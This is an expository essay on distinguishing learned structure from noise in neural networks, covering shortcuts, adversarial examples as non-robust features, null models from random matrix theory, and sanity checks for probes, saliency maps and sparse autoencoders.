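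This is good evidence that networks trade simplicity against accuracy roughly as a two-part code does, at least on this artificial task. However, the researchers estimated each model's length from the learning curve of a network that could use only one feature. The result therefore shows that we can predict which feature a network will choose from how quickly similar networks learn each one. That is a narrower claim than that networks prefer short programs. Real networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

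Any measure based on compression will reward a shortcut, because it depends only on how long the pattern takes to describe and how many bits it saves on data from the same source. Bits saved by using the background of a bird photo count the same as bits saved by using the bird. A low training loss also doesn't show that a network has stopped relying on the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that very large models may memorise the examples in which the shortcut fails.

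### Patterns that people take for noise

Image classifiers also use patterns that people can't see. An attacker can make a network classify a dog as a cat by changing the image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these changes add real signs of the other class. Researchers had often treated the altered images, called adversarial examples, as flaws in the network.

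"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

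Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as cat.
2. Change the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", and repeat the procedure for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

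The new training set looks to a person like pictures with random labels. A network that learned only from what people can see should do little better than chance on the test. In a second version, the researchers chose the new class by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that relied on visible features would label real dogs as cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
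|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from traces of visible features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Such traces can't explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, where visible features point to the wrong class.

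Researchers have since disputed how much the result explains. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that don't rely on such features and can't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the main experiment but concluded that some adversarial examples use patterns in the data while others exploit blind spots of one particular network.

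To distinguish one network's blind spots from patterns shared across networks, Crawford and colleagues checked whether an altered image also changed the predictions of four other networks, trained in the same way from different starting points. Small alterations often exploited blind spots, while larger ones mostly used shared patterns. After random cropping, rotation and similar changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their false class 95 per cent of the time, but images designed not to fool the other networks returned to their original class 86 per cent of the time.

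Another objection is that the invisible patterns may not be useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) constructed images that contained mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them by four methods. One method used labels and the other three did not, learning instead by tasks such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on natural images. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31 per cent of the accuracy achieved with natural images, compared with 79 per cent for robust features.

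Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. Their results show that these features are much less widely useful than visible ones, but not that the features are noise, since they still help a network that learns from labels. They may also be partly familiar to people, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

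The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits the definition of noise as relative to the observer, because the same pixels can be noise to a person and structure to a network. But it also raises a problem for anyone who uses a network to measure structure on a person's behalf, because the measurement includes patterns that the person can't check and an attacker can reverse.

### Does naming a task close the gap?

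*From Entropy to Epiplexity* distinguishes structure from usefulness. It describes epiplexity as the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content", and says that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any specific task. The distinction is reasonable because data are useful only for some purpose. For example, the metal token helps someone sort X-rays by hospital but doesn't help them diagnose pneumonia. The correlation between estimated structure and test scores is therefore a finding about particular datasets and tests, not a consequence of the definition.

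Conditional epiplexity can narrow the measure to a task such as image classification. If the observer is given the image and needs to predict only the label, the measure leaves out everything about the images that doesn't help predict the label, including most of the pixel noise.

Encoding labels given images doesn't remove shortcuts, however. Marty and colleagues did this too, and their code still favoured the shortcut when data were scarce. To remove it, we have to average the code length over the photographs the classifier will be used on. If the background in those photographs matches the bird only half the time, a model that still predicts the bird from the background with 95 per cent confidence needs an average of 2.2 bits per label, more than twice as many as random guessing, while the shape model still needs 0.08.

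Adversarial training makes a similar change to deal with non-robust features. It replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause by slightly altering the image, so a feature the attacker can reverse no longer helps reduce the loss.

For arbitrary facts, we could weight the code by the questions that users will ask. A birthday that thousands of people will look up would then be worth storing, even if it appears only once in the training data. But the learner has to select what to memorise before the questions are available, which is the problem Feldman described. Code length also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake, so confusing two equally likely drugs adds as many bits as confusing two equally likely birthdays.

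Conditioning on a task can therefore close much of the gap between structure and usefulness, but only if the task specifies what to predict, the conditions of use, and how harmful different mistakes are. The training data don't contain most of this information. Someone who has it can measure a model's performance on the task directly, and epiplexity then adds only a measure of how much the model had to learn to achieve that performance.

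Surplus description length, a measure Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up a learner's loss on a given task as it trains, after subtracting a baseline. If the learner uses a pretrained network, a smaller total means that the network already had more of what the task requires. We could therefore value a dataset by how much pretraining on it reduces this total. Structure that the task doesn't use would then add no value. The result would apply only to that task, and the dataset would still get credit for helping the learner exploit a shortcut in the task's examples.

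## Choosing the noise to compare with when studying trained models

Researchers also look for structure in a trained network's weights and activations. They pick a null model, which is an explicit random process that resembles the network or its data in some respects, work out what it would produce, and count only the excess as structure. Randomness deficiency works the same way, with fair coin flips as the null model. Coin flips are rarely a sensible comparison for a network, though, and the choice of null model can determine what a study finds.

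### Shuffled words and random words

Suppose we want to measure the structure in a book's sequence of words. One null model draws each word uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Another shuffles the book's own words. A word takes 15.6 bits under the first null model, and 10.9 under the second if the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i, as is roughly true of English. At one bit per character, real prose takes about 5 or 6 bits per word. The book therefore has about 10 bits of structure per word compared with uniformly drawn words, but only about 5 compared with its own words shuffled.

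The difference comes from word frequencies. A network that has learned only how common each word is has learned a lot by the first comparison and nothing by the second. Shuffling also preserves the subject, since a shuffled *Moby-Dick* still contains the word "whale" unusually often. A third null model could shuffle whole sentences, which would preserve most of the grammar too. Each null model destroys some regularities and keeps others, and the excess measures the ones it destroys, so none of the three is the single correct choice.

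If a null model is too complicated for a formula, researchers can simulate it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on B random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small p-value rules out only the null model that produced the random versions.

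The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found places in the scan that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

### A real direction that noise can hide

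Random matrix theory gives exact predictions for one common null model. Suppose we record the activations of 1,000 neurons on 4,000 inputs and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the data along perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the data vary most.

If the activations are independent noise with a variance of 1, the true variance is 1 in every direction. The measured eigenvalues still spread out, because some directions vary more than others by chance and the calculation picks out the extremes. For large matrices they fill the range from

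(1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)²

where c is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. Here c is 0.25, so the range is 0.25 to 2.25. Noise alone can therefore produce a direction that seems to have more than twice the average variance.

Now suppose one direction has a larger true variance, ℓ. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* that the largest eigenvalue separates from the others only if ℓ is greater than 1 + √c, which is 1.5 in this example. Above that threshold, the largest eigenvalue is close to ℓ × (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

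| True variance of the direction | Largest measured eigenvalue | Outside the noise range? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (noise only) | 2.25 | no |
| 1.4 | 2.25 | no |
| 2 | 2.5 | yes |
| 3 | 3.4 | yes |

A direction with a variance of 1.4 is a real departure from the noise, but the largest eigenvalue is about the same as it would be without that direction. The other eigenvalues don't reveal it either, because a few unusual directions leave the overall distribution of eigenvalues unchanged, as *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) explains. The direction with a variance of 2 is visible, but its measured variance is a quarter too high, and the squared cosine of the angle between the measured and true directions is only 0.6.

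The original proof covers complex-valued data. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, worked out how the largest eigenvalue behaves near the threshold when the data is real-valued.

More data lowers the threshold. With more than 6,250 inputs instead of 4,000 (6.25 per dimension), a variance of 1.4 becomes detectable. Prior knowledge helps even more. Someone who already suspected the right direction could measure the variance along it alone. With 4,000 samples of noise, that measurement has a standard error of about 0.022, so a value of 1.4 would be about 18 standard errors above 1. The direction is undetectable only to someone who has to search all directions at once, as in the salmon problem.

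### The spectra of trained weights

The same null model applies to a network's weights. A layer's weights are usually independent random numbers before training, so the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW, suitably scaled, fill a predictable range. Eigenvalues outside this range after training suggest that the layer has learned something.

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) sorts layers into five main phases by the shape of their spectrum. In one phase, most eigenvalues stay within the noise range and a few lie above it, like the direction with a variance of 2. In the last phase, the spectrum is heavy-tailed, which means that eigenvalues become rarer only gradually as they get larger. The formula for ordinary noise fits such a layer badly or not at all. No particular size separates signal from noise, so we can't count everything above a cut-off as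 learned and discard the rest. The paper's examples include a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

A heavy tail is harder to interpret. Martin and Mahoney compared the AlexNet layer with a random matrix of the same shape whose entries came from a heavy-tailed distribution. They borrowed this kind of matrix from physics, where it models strongly correlated systems. But the comparison matrix's entries are independent, so a heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't by itself show that a layer's weights are arranged in any meaningful way. A few very large weights in random places could also produce one.

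We could separate the two explanations by shuffling the trained weights within the matrix, as we shuffled the words of the book. This keeps every weight but destroys the arrangement, so if the tail disappears, it must have come from the arrangement. Even then, we couldn't tell from the spectrum whether the layer had learned a rule or memorised its training examples, since memorising random labels also requires the weights to change.

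### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small model trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy may mean that the network represents the property, or that the probe learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model.

The control task assigns each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

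| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can also memorise most of the random tags, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random answers (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

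The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

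Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task used to measure selectivity is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only needs to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Replacing the trained network with a random one lowered that accuracy substantially, so it also depends on the network's activations. A layer could therefore have low selectivity because it represents word identity very clearly, even if it represents grammar just as well.

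Control tasks remain the baseline that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes for probes. Newer studies adapt them to the particular shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from a language model's internal states. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. The paper used two controls:

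- All states at the same position received one random label. This control shows how well a probe can do from position alone.
- The researchers shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. This keeps the success rate at every position but makes it random which states succeed.

All 50 of the main probes did better than their counterparts under the second control. The average lead was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The results therefore still support the finding that these states carry information about success beyond their position.

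*Refit the Probe* (2026) provides an even clearer case, using artificial tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The control gave each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, where the baseline is 50 per cent, control probes were right between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent of the time, while the real probes were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time. Results were similar for matching brackets, where the real probes were 100 per cent accurate against a baseline of 24 per cent. The networks clearly represent these quantities in a form that a simple probe can read.

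### Probes on random networks

Another control keeps the labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. The probes' first task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on random networks.

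A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so an average over the review can reveal whether it contains words like "terrible". BERT may have learned something about sentiment, but this experiment can't separate what it learned from what was already in the words. For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model did beat the random networks, although by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

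The third test concerned the well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Researchers had found that a linear probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. The paper repeated this with Pythia-160m and with random versions of it that kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

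The claim about a map therefore holds in a weaker form. Much of the map is already present in the embeddings, and the later layers preserve it and improve it slightly. Because this null model's embeddings were trained, the comparison measures only what the layers above them add. A comparison with a fully random network would also have measured what training added to the embeddings.

### Saliency maps

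A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly permuted labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

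The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Maps of it changed considerably in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

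Two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, produced maps that still showed the outline of a bird when the model's weights were random. But these maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that judging maps by eye is unreliable.

Guided backpropagation may have failed partly because of the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered to each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single object, the object's edges and the pixels that matter may largely coincide, so a method can seem to ignore the network's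 weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

Passing the test shows only that a method's output depends on the model's weights. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps from its new method changed greatly when the weights were randomized, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses, which the result alone does not establish.

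### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept. To check, they have a language model describe what activates a feature, then measure how well a language model given only that description can predict which words activate the feature.

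Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to the Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to several random versions of each:

- the model as it was before training;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
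- the trained model, with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a word appeared.

In many settings, the first three versions scored about as well as the trained model, especially at the larger sizes. Only the last version scored close to chance. The first three versions give each word a consistent vector and the last one doesn't, which suggests that the high scores come from this consistency. Many features in the random networks responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "small", and such features are very easy to describe.

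Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random networks. Some features in the trained models, such as one covering economic development and business, responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The claim that trained transformers contain features more abstract than single words therefore survived this control, although the spread is only a rough measure of abstraction. However, the control showed that a high average score does not prove that such features exist.

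According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the findings of Heap and colleagues but attributed some of the similarity to the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

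The null model can also randomise the SAE instead of the transformer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at random values. An SAE's decoder contains each feature's direction, and its encoder determines when the feature is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

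| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different types of SAE and different settings, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The soft-frozen version's descriptions were also about as accurate as the trained SAE's (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

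The soft-frozen version, however, is a doubtful stand-in for noise. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point still allows a cosine of 0.6 with some other, learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so this version can learn a great deal. The strictly frozen versions are closer to a real null model, and they fall well short of the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing. They match or nearly match it at identifying a concept from one feature, probably because a dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that fit almost any concept by chance. That measure therefore fails the control more clearly than the others.

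It is also useful to repeat the training with a different random start and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. The other features may still describe something real in the activations, but they aren't the only way to divide the activations up.

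To test the measures directly, researchers need data whose true features they know. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely. The SAEs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the true features, and with SAEs whose weights are random or shuffled. A sound benchmark has to rank the perfect SAE above the trained ones and the random or shuffled ones below them.
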